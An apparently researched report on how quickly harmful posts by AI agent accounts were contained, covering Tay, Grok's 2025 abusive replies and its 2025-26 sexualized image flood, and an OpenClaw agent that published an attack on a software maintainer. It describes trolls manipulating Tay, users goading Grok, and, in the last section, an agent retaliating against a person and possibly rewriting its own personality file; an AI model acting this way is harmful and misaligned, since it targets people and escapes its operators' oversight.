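No public record of an agent account's harmful posts gives the time and views of each one, but press reports and company statements provide a rough timeline of two well-known failures. Microsoft's Tay turned abusive on Twitter in March 2016, and Grok did so on X in July 2025, after a smaller failure that May. Tay was online for 16 hours, and xAI says the update it blames for Grok's behavior in July was also active for 16 hours. Neither figure measures how long it took to contain the harmful posts.

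### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016. The chatbot posed as a young American woman and kept people talking by repeating and elaborating on what they wrote. According to *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024), a coordinated group of trolls took only hours to find weaknesses in its defenses and lure it into racist and sexually explicit comments. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay at first parroted abusive users and later wrote abuse of its own.

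Tay signed off just after midnight. eWeek put the account's output at more than 96,000 tweets, or about 6,000 an hour over 16 hours. That figure includes all of Tay's tweets, many of which were presumably harmless. There seems to be no published count of the abusive tweets or of how many people saw them.

Microsoft shut Tay down 16 hours after launch. The first abusive tweet came some time after launch, so Tay was abusive for less than 16 hours before the shutdown. Microsoft deleted some of the worst tweets, but several were still up when eWeek reported the shutdown. Fortune (2016) found screenshots of many deleted tweets still circulating. The game developer Zoe Quinn had posted one, of a tweet in which Tay insulted her.

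A Microsoft representative, quoted in The Express Tribune, blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" and said the company became aware of it within the first 24 hours. It is unclear from this statement whether Microsoft's staff spotted the problem or learned of it from the public. On 25 March, Microsoft apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and promised to bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious intent.

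Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online five days later while testing it. After a few tweets about drugs, the account got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Most replies stay out of followers' feeds, but these tweets mentioned Tay's own username and so appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Microsoft took Tay offline again. The tweets were more annoying than harmful, but the incident shows that a shutdown can fail if a routine test can restart the account.

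Fortune quotes the AI expert Azeem Azhar, who thought Microsoft could have blocked a list of terms or moderated Tay by hand for the first few days. Checking every tweet, at 6,000 tweets an hour and ten seconds each, would have taken about 17 people at a time, which Microsoft could surely have afforded. Tay would not yet have been an agent account, however, because a person would have approved each post.

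Microsoft did something closer to this with Zo, the chatbot it released later that year. Staff monitored Zo's conversations in near real time, partly with word clouds, which print the most common words in the largest type. When users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan organized an attack, Microsoft this time learned of it from its own monitoring, as staff saw the word "Tay" suddenly grow. More than 900 people sent Zo almost 200,000 messages before the team stopped the attack after six days. Zo's record is not directly comparable with Tay's, because Zo mostly talked to people in messaging apps, where an abusive reply has a small audience. Brinkman and Grudin add that the protection was extremely costly and affected the mental health of the employees who worked on it.

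### Grok in May 2025

According to xAI, someone changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's request. Grok then began to answer questions about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of HBO Max with remarks about the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this went on for several hours before the replies stopped and someone deleted many of them. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) also puts the episode at a few hours. The time to containment cannot be estimated more precisely without the times of the first reply and the last deletion.

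xAI explained itself late on Thursday, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. It called the change an "unauthorized modification" that had violated its policies, but did not name whoever made it. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* suspects Elon Musk, xAI's owner, who had shared a misleading post about murdered white farmers the day before. The article concedes that it has no proof.

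Two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media also pointed to the system prompt. They said editing it was the way to change a chatbot's output very quickly, with no regard for side effects. An operator can presumably undo such an edit just as quickly, which may be why the episode was short. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a "24/7 monitoring team" for bad answers that its automated systems missed. Less than eight weeks later, Grok failed again after an update that went live at night.

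### Grok in July 2025

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the weekend, xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, a separate code update went live. According to the company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), this update brought back instructions that xAI had stopped using.

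By Tuesday, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Many of its replies concerned a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists". Grok commented on the surname with "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes how Andrew Torba, the founder of a social network known for extremist content, drew attention to the replies. A user commenting on Torba's post then got Grok to recommend Hitler as the man to deal with the "problem". Grok also wrote a poem in Turkish threatening President Erdoğan, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk's xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025).

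xAI says the update was live for 16 hours before it disabled the chatbot, which puts the end at 3 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday, or 6 p.m. Eastern. That fits the timeline from Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. At around 6 p.m. Eastern, Grok called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error", and at about 7 p.m. a notice on its account announced that the company was removing inappropriate posts. The end of the text replies is less certain. NPR reports that they appeared to stop by Tuesday afternoon, while The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* relays a report that the change came on Tuesday night.

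xAI apologized late on Friday night, and Grok was soon posting on X again.

How long the update was live is a poor guide to when the harmful posts began or when the last of them disappeared. When The Decoder described the removal notice, some of the posts were gone and others were still accessible. No source gives the date of the last deletion. The start is just as uncertain, because Grok had been making antisemitic remarks before the update. Swindle, in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*, describes replies over the weekend that repeated a common antisemitic trope. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* dates the change to "the last couple days".

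| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Faulty update live, by xAI's account | 16 hours |
| Faulty update goes live to removal notice | 17 hours |
| End of the weekend to removal notice | 40 hours |

The containment window was longer than 40 hours if the weekend replies count as part of the incident, because deletion was incomplete when the notice went up. Without those replies, the first harmful post may have come at any time between the update and Tuesday morning, when xAI says it noticed the problem. Even if it came as late as noon Pacific time, the window was longer than four hours.

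### How many people saw it

No one seems to have published totals for Grok's abusive posts or their views. The dataset that Migliarini and colleagues collected cannot provide them because it may be missing the worst replies. The closest figure is in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025), where Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council notes that Grok had used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times. Some of those uses may have been innocent, and many of Grok's abusive posts did not include the phrase.

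Based on Mei and colleagues' figures from later that year, Grok posted 13,000 replies an hour, which averaged 147 views each. At that rate, it would have posted about 208,000 replies in 16 hours. If 500 of them were abusive, that would be about one in 400, and they would have received about 74,000 views in total.

The true number of views is probably much higher, because some of the threads drew far more viewers than average. Gizmodo reproduces a post from 12:25 p.m. on 8 July in which a user asks Grok for more examples like Steinberg. That post had 24,600 views when someone captured it, and three Grok replies with that many views each would match the total for all 500 average replies. These figures also exclude copies. Wired's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) notes that users preserved deleted posts in screenshots, which spread rapidly across X according to the Blue Square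 Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism.

### xAI's explanation and its critics

xAI says it traced the problem by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions to see whether the bad replies continue. It blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its values and to go along with hate speech already present in a thread. Abuse could then feed on itself, since a hostile reply from Grok becomes part of the thread that shapes its next one.

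Musk said more briefly that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This fits the posts that users goaded it into writing, but not all of the posts. Engadget reports that Grok used the number 88, a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", without prompting, and brought up Steinberg in unrelated posts. In its fuller statement, xAI said the old code made Grok susceptible to extremist views in existing posts by X users, whether or not the person asking had shown any hostility, which fits these cases better.

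The weekend replies are harder for xAI to explain because they came before the update. Reichlin-Melnick blamed the instructions Musk had "put in a few days ago", and NPR also traces Grok's behavior to the weekend's prompt change. On Tuesday, xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction, which is not among the three lines the company blamed. Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence in the prompt can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds.

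Both explanations could be true, since the weekend instruction may have started Grok's drift toward abuse and Monday's update may have made it much worse. Outsiders can't easily test this, because xAI removed the instruction and the old code at around the same time and has not said how often Grok turned abusive with either one alone. How quickly xAI responded depends on the cause. xAI stopped the replies within 16 hours if the update was the whole cause, but if the trouble began with the weekend instruction, it left the account running for two days after the first public warnings and updated it in the meantime.

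### Who noticed, and what xAI did next

In July, people complained publicly about Grok's posts before xAI acted. Reuters' *X removes posts by Musk chatbot Grok after antisemitism complaints* (2025) reports that the removals followed complaints from X users and the Anti-Defamation League, a group that fights antisemitism. The removal notice described what xAI had done "since being made aware of the content" and thanked X's users for helping it identify problems. The later apology instead says xAI "observed undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July. Both accounts may be true, since staff could have seen the responses by reading the complaints.

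Earlier, in February 2025, users had also found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said the company reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out.

xAI's promised monitoring team does not seem to have shortened the July incident much. The update went live at 11 p.m., and the company reports noticing nothing until morning. Perhaps Grok wrote little abuse overnight, or perhaps nobody who could act was watching.

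The delay after detection is easier to criticize. If xAI noticed the problem in the morning and disabled the chatbot at 3 p.m., both Pacific time, the account stayed up for at least three hours after the company knew. xAI says it began investigating immediately, but it could have paused the account before looking for the cause. An automatic alarm could also pause an account before anyone understands the fault.

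When xAI did act, it first limited Grok to replying with images, and later Grok stopped producing those too. Switching to images prevents new abusive text while keeping part of the service running, but it leaves existing posts up. It also relies on the images being harmless, and Grok's images caused another incident the following winter.

### Antisemitic posts by people on X

Antisemitic posts by people often stay on X far longer. *A Home for Hate* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and the Jewish Council for Public Affairs, examined English-language posts on X from February 2024 to January 2025. The researchers searched for keywords and had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify 1.1 million posts. GPT-4o labelled 679,584 of them as antisemitic and likely to break X's rules. Those posts had at least 193 million views, an average of about 284 each.

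The researchers then took the 100 most viewed posts in each of three categories: claims of Jewish control, claims that Jews are satanic, and Holocaust denial. X or the users themselves had taken some kind of action on 36 of the 300, or 12%:

| Action | Posts |
|---|---|
| X limited the post's visibility | 21 |
| X or the user removed the post | 6 |
| A community note appeared | 4 |
| The account no longer existed | 3 |
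| X suspended the account | 2 |

Only 11 of the 300 posts were gone, and users may have deleted some of those themselves. The 21 posts with limited visibility still had 2.8 million views in total. Community notes were little more effective, appearing for only 22% of the views on the four posts that had them.

The 12% probably understates how often X acts. The study included only posts that had been online for at least a month, so it missed any that X deleted quickly. It also selected the most viewed posts, which leaves out those that X restricted before they could spread. The posts that X missed matter most for exposure, though. GPT-4o's labels had an accuracy score of 85% against manual checks, and the study covered only text.

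This is also not a matched comparison with Grok. Grok's posts made international news within hours, and a company has a strong reason to delete abuse published under its own product's name. But xAI was X's parent company in July 2025, so the same owner was responsible for both the fast response and the slow one. Much of the difference in speed is probably due to the task.

xAI could stop Grok with one decision about one account, and a mistake would have cost users little more than a few hours without a chatbot. It could also undo its own update, since it knew what it had changed. The posts in *A Home for Hate* came from more than 159,000 users. A platform that suspends people has to judge each case and deal with those it gets wrong. If 15% of GPT-4o's labels were mistaken, deleting everything it flagged would remove about 100,000 posts that were not antisemitic.

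Ten accounts received 32% of all the likes in the study, from 675 posts that made up about 0.1% of all posts in the study. X could have reviewed those accounts by hand, but the researchers identified them by adding up a year of likes, and a moderator has to recognize such an account while its posts are still spreading.

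## The Grok image flood of winter 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, xAI limited Grok to image replies to stop it from posting abuse. In December, xAI gave Grok's account on X an image editor, and users found they could tag it under a stranger's photograph to get a sexualized version as a public reply. A person requested each picture, but nobody approved it before Grok posted it, so Grok was still acting as an agent account.

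### One public act instead of four steps

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, by Nicolò Fontana, Vahid Rahimzadeh and Savvas Zannettou, explains that making and publishing a fake sexual image of a real person used to take four steps. The maker had to find a capable tool, usually a dedicated app or website, get a photograph of the target, generate the image in private, and then publish it somewhere else. Each step took some effort, and the maker could still change their mind before publishing. Grok combined all four steps on X, where the tool was built in, the photograph was often already posted, and generating the image also published it.

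The pictures also tended to appear where the target might see them. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of the replies were to someone else's post. At least a quarter of all mentions asked for an image. The reply percentages also include mentions that only asked a question, but image requests probably followed a similar pattern. Bouchaud describes strangers replying to teenagers' pictures of themselves and asking Grok to sexualize them. View counts understate the harm in such cases, because even if only a few dozen people see the picture, they may be the target's friends and classmates.

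### From the first requests to the January restrictions

Requests on X to undress people in images increased throughout December, according to AI Forensics' policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The brief reports that Grok posted an apology on 28 December for sexualized images of two girls aged about 12 to 16. Grok wrote the apology, so it does not show that anyone at xAI knew about the images by then.

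Demand for Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. Grok posted more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

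The surge seems to have peaked around 2 January. Over ten minutes at midday US Eastern time that day, Reuters counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis, according to DW. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on 6 January that the company had seen the highest engagement in its history over four days that month, but he did not mention the images.

X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users on 8 January (9 January in some reports, probably because of time zones). On 14 January it announced that nobody, paying or not, could use the account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

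Musk, xAI's owner, knew about the problem for days before the company acted, whereas it was unclear how soon xAI had noticed the problem in July. He wrote on 3 January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and X imposed the paywall five days later. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) estimated that Grok posted an average of 190 sexualized images a minute during the period. At that rate, it would have posted nearly 1.4 million in those five days.

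xAI also had no faulty update to undo. AI Forensics points out that simple, direct requests worked, so users did not have to trick the system. Stopping the images meant restricting a new feature during a week of record traffic, and few employees may have been in a position to argue for that. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a report that Grok's safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025.

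### Two estimates of the number of images

CCDH and the New York Times each estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualized:

| | CCDH | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January |
| People counted | Men, women and children | Women |
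| Sexualized share | 65% | At least 41% |
| Sexualized images | 3.0 million | 1.8 million |

CCDH used an AI tool to help classify its sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, including 101 that probably showed children. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, so the 101 images yield an estimate of about 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages would widen it. Sampling error hardly affects the estimate of 3 million sexualized images, which depends much more on what CCDH counted as sexualized.

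The New York Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to identify which of those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

The CCDH and New York Times estimates are similar for sexualized images of women. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost two million of the images in CCDH's estimate showed women. That is at most 43% of all the images Grok posted, compared with at least 41% in the New York Times analysis. Most of the 1.2 million gap between the two totals therefore comes from the images of men and children that CCDH included. CCDH also covered two more days, and the New York Times describes its figure as conservative. In Bouchaud's sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, 53% showed someone in minimal attire, and 81% of those were of women, which is also 43% of the sample.

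A 24-hour analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh found a higher share of sexualized images (85%, according to TechSpot) but a lower count. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* gives her count as up to 6,700 an hour, while CCDH's estimate implies an average of about 11,400. Oh may have captured only part of Grok's output.

Neither CCDH nor the New York Times assessed consent. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, and did not look at the request behind it. Its total can therefore include people who altered their own photographs and invented people generated from text descriptions. It is not known how many of the January images were nonconsensual. The scale was new either way. Conger and colleagues report that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for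 fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. At CCDH's average rate, Grok posted that many sexualized images in less than four hours.

The estimates do not cover views either. If each image got 147 views, the average for Grok's replies in autumn 2025, 3 million images would have had about 440 million views. The true figure could be much higher, because pictures may attract more attention than text, or much lower, because each image was competing with millions of others.

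### What stayed online

On 15 January, a week after the paywall and a day after the wider block, 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. If the sample is representative, about 6,800 such images were still accessible. Engadget reported that even when a post was gone, anyone with the image's direct web address could still open it. The containment window, counted from the first day of CCDH's data, was therefore longer than 17 days.

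There seems to be no similar figure for images of adults. X had the clearest legal reason to delete the images of children, so it probably left a larger share of the images of adults online. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported nonconsensual sexual images to X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported through its nonconsensual nudity form, but it quickly removed those reported as copyright violations.

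In a letter to xAI, the attorneys general of more than 30 US states and territories also demanded that the company remove the nonconsensual images Grok had already produced, according to the D.C. Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*. They also wanted every X user to be able to decide whether Grok may edit their content.

### Grok's images in February and March

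Fontana and colleagues studied the images Grok still produced after the restrictions. X declined to give them data, so they set up ten accounts that checked Grok's public replies at random times. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of these, and they could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to explicitly ask for an intimate image of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. A human annotator then confirmed 1,526 of them, which is 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Only one annotator did this step, to limit how many people had to see the material. On a test sample of 200 conversations, three annotators had agreed substantially but not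 completely.

About 81% of the targets appeared to be women or girls. The model classified nearly a quarter as private individuals, but that figure is rough because the model correctly identified a target's public role just 52% of the time.

About half or more of the abusive images were still online when the team analyzed them. Users or X had probably deleted at least some of the images in the 1,436 conversations that the team could not retrieve for analysis. Even if all of those conversations had contained nonconsensual intimate images, the 1,526 confirmed cases would still be just over half of the total.

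CCDH's 65% and this 3% measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much X reduced the problem. A picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit counts towards the 65% but not the 3%, which covers only explicit requests for intimate images of real people. CCDH's share would have been lower under the stricter definition, but its data cannot show how much lower. The people making requests had also changed, because only subscribers could generate images by February. The study began a month after the last restriction, and Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the share of abusive images rose or fell.

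The volume of images clearly fell. Grok generated an image in only 2.5% of the conversations in the study, whereas at least a quarter of mentions in late December had asked for one. If Grok was still posting about 13,000 replies an hour, as in autumn 2025, it was producing some 330 images an hour, compared with an average of about 20,000 at the height of the flood. About ten of the 330 would have been nonconsensual intimate images, or 240 a day.

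### How well each restriction worked

The paywall throttled the account, slowing its posting without deleting anything. According to AI Forensics, verified users, who are mostly subscribers, made 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. If these users kept requesting images at the same rate, the total fell by 78%. Like a full shutdown, a paywall does not require anyone to judge individual posts, but it also blocks harmless requests and lets anyone willing to pay continue. AI Forensics complains that X "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

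A fee is also unlikely to deter the most persistent users. In the February and March data, 170 people who had obtained at least two nonconsensual images accounted for 56% of the confirmed cases, and the nine most active users for 20%. Blocking every user immediately after their first confirmed case would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%, provided they did not open new accounts.

The block of 14 January targeted the content itself. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10% by 13–14 January. Most of that drop must have preceded the announcement, so X had probably begun filtering requests earlier, or subscribers were asking for different things. Combined with a 78% drop in volume, a fall from 50% to 10% would cut the number of such images by more than 95%.

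The block had gaps, however. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that it covered altered photographs of real people everywhere, but newly generated images only where they were illegal. AI Forensics could still get sexualized images of people from Grok on 20 January. By late March, the production of nonconsensual images by Grok's account on X had slowed greatly but not stopped. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters findings that Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

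Grok's own app and website were a bigger gap. Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) reported on 15 January that the new limits applied to all Grok users, but a week later Conger and colleagues wrote that people could still make sexual images in private on the app and website. "All" may have meant both free and paying users of the Grok account on X. Moving image generation off X meant that users again had to publish a picture as a separate step after making it, which probably reduced exposure, but not every picture stayed private. In June, Wired found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

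Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. A national block can keep people in that country from seeing the images, but it doesn't stop copies from being seen elsewhere. These two blocks may have done more by putting pressure on X, which announced its wider block two days later, but several other governments also complained, so it is hard to say which mattered. Particle News' *Estimate puts Grok's sexualized outputs at 3 million in 11 days* reports that Malaysia lifted its block after Grok gained new safeguards, while Indonesia's was still in force in late January.

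### The investigations

The formal investigations have taken much longer. None of the main cases had produced a final decision by early December 2026:

| Authority | Start | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutors | 2 January | Investigating judges took over on 7 May |
| Ofcom, the UK media regulator | 12 January | Narrowed on 14 October, no provisional finding |
| European Commission | Early 2026 | No outcome by 3 December |
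| Virginia and Oregon | 23 November | Lawsuits filed |

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows why such a case takes time. The regulator has to gather evidence, issue a provisional notice and consider X's response before it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

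Ofcom's case does not cover xAI, which makes Grok. Ofcom decided on 3 February that the company was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar gap, because it covers X but not Grok's separate app and website, according to AI Forensics. The UK and EU laws therefore apply more easily to X, the platform, than to xAI, the operator, even though the two companies had the same owner.

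The Commission's case depends partly on whether X assessed the risks of Grok beforehand, as the Act requires of very large platforms. Vergnolle notes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that X had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". On 8 January, the Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

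The French investigation also covers other complaints about X, including some about its algorithms. Police searched the company's Paris office on 3 February, as Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk did not appear when prosecutors summoned him for questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that prosecutors have asked the judges to place him and his companies under formal investigation.

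Virginia and Oregon are suing X and SpaceX, which bought xAI in February. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an automated summary of a Wired story, says the states accuse the companies of choosing weak safeguards to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals. They also allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material, which could not act on 90% of them. If that is true, the incomplete reports probably delayed the authorities' response.

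An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions will achieve much while the Commission has yet to enforce the rules it had when the flood began.

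## An agent with an unknown operator attacks a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun published an article of about 1,100 words attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software developer who had rejected its code. Unlike Grok's operator, the person running the agent was unknown, and stayed silent for about six days.

The article appeared on the agent's blog, and the agent linked to it from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss changes to it, so the case provides little evidence about how fast an agent's posts spread through a social network's feed. It is still relevant to social networks because the same kind of agent can run an account there, and its operator would be just as hard to find. People also spread the story to forums and news sites, where most readers probably first heard of it.

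### OpenClaw and the personality file

Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a computer. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project in November 2025, according to *ASTELD* (2026), which uses OpenClaw as a case study in classifying AI agents. At first, OpenClaw let people control their computers by sending messages from their phones. Its name changed from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw within days in late January, after the AI company Anthropic raised trademark concerns. By mid-February it had 196,000 stars on GitHub, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

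OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and works with models from different companies. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) notes that no central server sits between the user and the agent. So OpenClaw's developers presumably can't switch off someone else's agent, whereas xAI could stop Grok with one decision.

A plain text file called SOUL.md describes each agent's personality. The agent reads it at the start of every session and can rewrite it. Rathbun's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and never let anyone bully it. Its only firm rules were not to be an asshole and not to leak private information, and it described everything else as "fair game".

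In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts, Shambaugh remarks on how tame this file is. It has none of the elaborate tricks people usually need to make a model misbehave. But it let the agent decide what counted as bullying, and the agent treated a rejected contribution as discrimination.

The operator later said they had given the agent very little guidance. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and its job was to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work. When it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

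### From rejection to shutdown

Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a chart-drawing library for the programming language Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers require every submission of new code to involve a person who understands the code. Shambaugh closed the agent's submission because of this rule and because he had written up the task as practice for newcomers.

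Rathbun described what came next in *Two Hours of War* (2026), a log on its blog. It looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and found an accepted change with a 25% speedup, compared with 36% for its own. It then published an article accusing him of hypocrisy and posted a link under the closed submission. According to the log, all this happened within two hours of Rathbun submitting the code. Shambaugh says the article also speculated about his insecurities, used personal information from elsewhere online and presented invented details as fact.

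| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 February | Shambaugh rejects the code | Reported |
| Early Wednesday 11 February | The agent publishes the attack | Day reported, hour inferred |
| Wednesday 11 February | The agent apologizes | Reported |
| Thursday 12 February | Shambaugh publishes his first blog post | Reported |
| Friday 13 February | The agent's 59-hour run of activity ends | Inferred from the weekday |
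| About 17 February | The operator makes an anonymous statement | Inferred from the six-day wait |
| Soon afterwards | The agent stops posting on GitHub | Inferred, no exact date |

Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's schedule, including the hour of the attack, from GitHub activity records. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into that period. It was still submitting code to other projects the following week.

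It is unclear whether anyone removed the article. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reported that it was gone, although a copy remained in GitHub's version history. Shambaugh later wrote that the article had not come down after the apology, so it may have disappeared only temporarily.

If only harmful posts count, the agent stopped quickly, because it apologized and does not seem to have attacked anyone else. That was luck, since the agent could have attacked the next maintainer who turned it away until the operator shut it down. An earlier shutdown would have removed that risk but would hardly have reduced exposure, because nearly all the harm came from one article that was already online.

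### Whether the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent.

The maintainer's case that the agent acted on its own starts with its 59-hour run, because no person could have kept typing that long. The agent also researched him and wrote two long posts faster than a person could have. The operator's statement has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts use straight ones, which suggests different writers. A troll would probably not have apologized and then gone back to fixing bugs, as the agent did.

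The 75% covers two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative personality file, or the agent may have made a milder one combative by editing it. Misspellings such as "1st ammendment" suggest a human author, but the operator claimed not to know when the lines about free speech and standing firm had appeared. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two.

For the 20% estimate, Shambaugh notes that the operator is anonymous, could have invented both the statement and the file, and could have sent the agent instructions at any time. Profit was also a possible motive, since someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story taking off, though he thinks opportunists with no link to the agent probably did that. The main evidence for the 5% estimate is that nobody had seen an attack like this before.

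Others were less convinced that the agent had acted autonomously. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* concluded that public information couldn't show whether it had. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* found it plausible that someone desperate for attention had staged the whole episode. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might attack a maintainer unprompted, but pointed out that prompting one to do it is trivial. After the operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, a commenter on the forum Hacker News argued that its appearance there proved a person had been able to post to the blog all along.

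The sceptics are right that the activity record can't settle the matter. It makes it very unlikely that a person typed everything, but someone could still have given the agent one short instruction in the eighth hour, and Shambaugh accepts that someone could have steered it part of the time. The operator's messages to the agent would help, but only a few quoted lines are public. So the choice between 75% and 20% depends heavily on the word of the anonymous operator, who has a reason to play down their role.

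If the operator read and approved the article first, it was not strictly a post by an agent account. Shambaugh thinks the difference matters little to victims, because targeted harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace either way.

### Who spread the attack

There seem to be no published view counts for the article, so nobody can say exactly how much of its exposure came from the agent's own audience. That audience was probably tiny, since it consisted of readers of a little-known blog and people following a technical discussion about a small change to Matplotlib.

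Shambaugh's reply brought the attack wider attention. He spent hours on the day of the attack drafting a blog post, hoping to establish his version of events before people accepted the agent's. Willison linked to the post on 12 February, Hacker News users debated it, and The Register and the Wall Street Journal covered the story. The security expert Bruce Schneier shared it with his readers a week later, in *Malicious AI* (2026). Four of the six reports listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* are Shambaugh's own posts.

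Many of these readers never opened the article attacking Shambaugh, so not all of them count towards its exposure. But Shambaugh's first post spread the article by linking to it and quoting it, much as Zoe Quinn's screenshot spread Tay's insult in 2016.

Shambaugh reported in his second post that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog instead of to his own account of events or the full GitHub discussion. He did not count systematically, and people who comment are not typical readers. Still, the pattern suggests that which link people share affects what readers believe, and that the attack does more harm when people see it without the reply.

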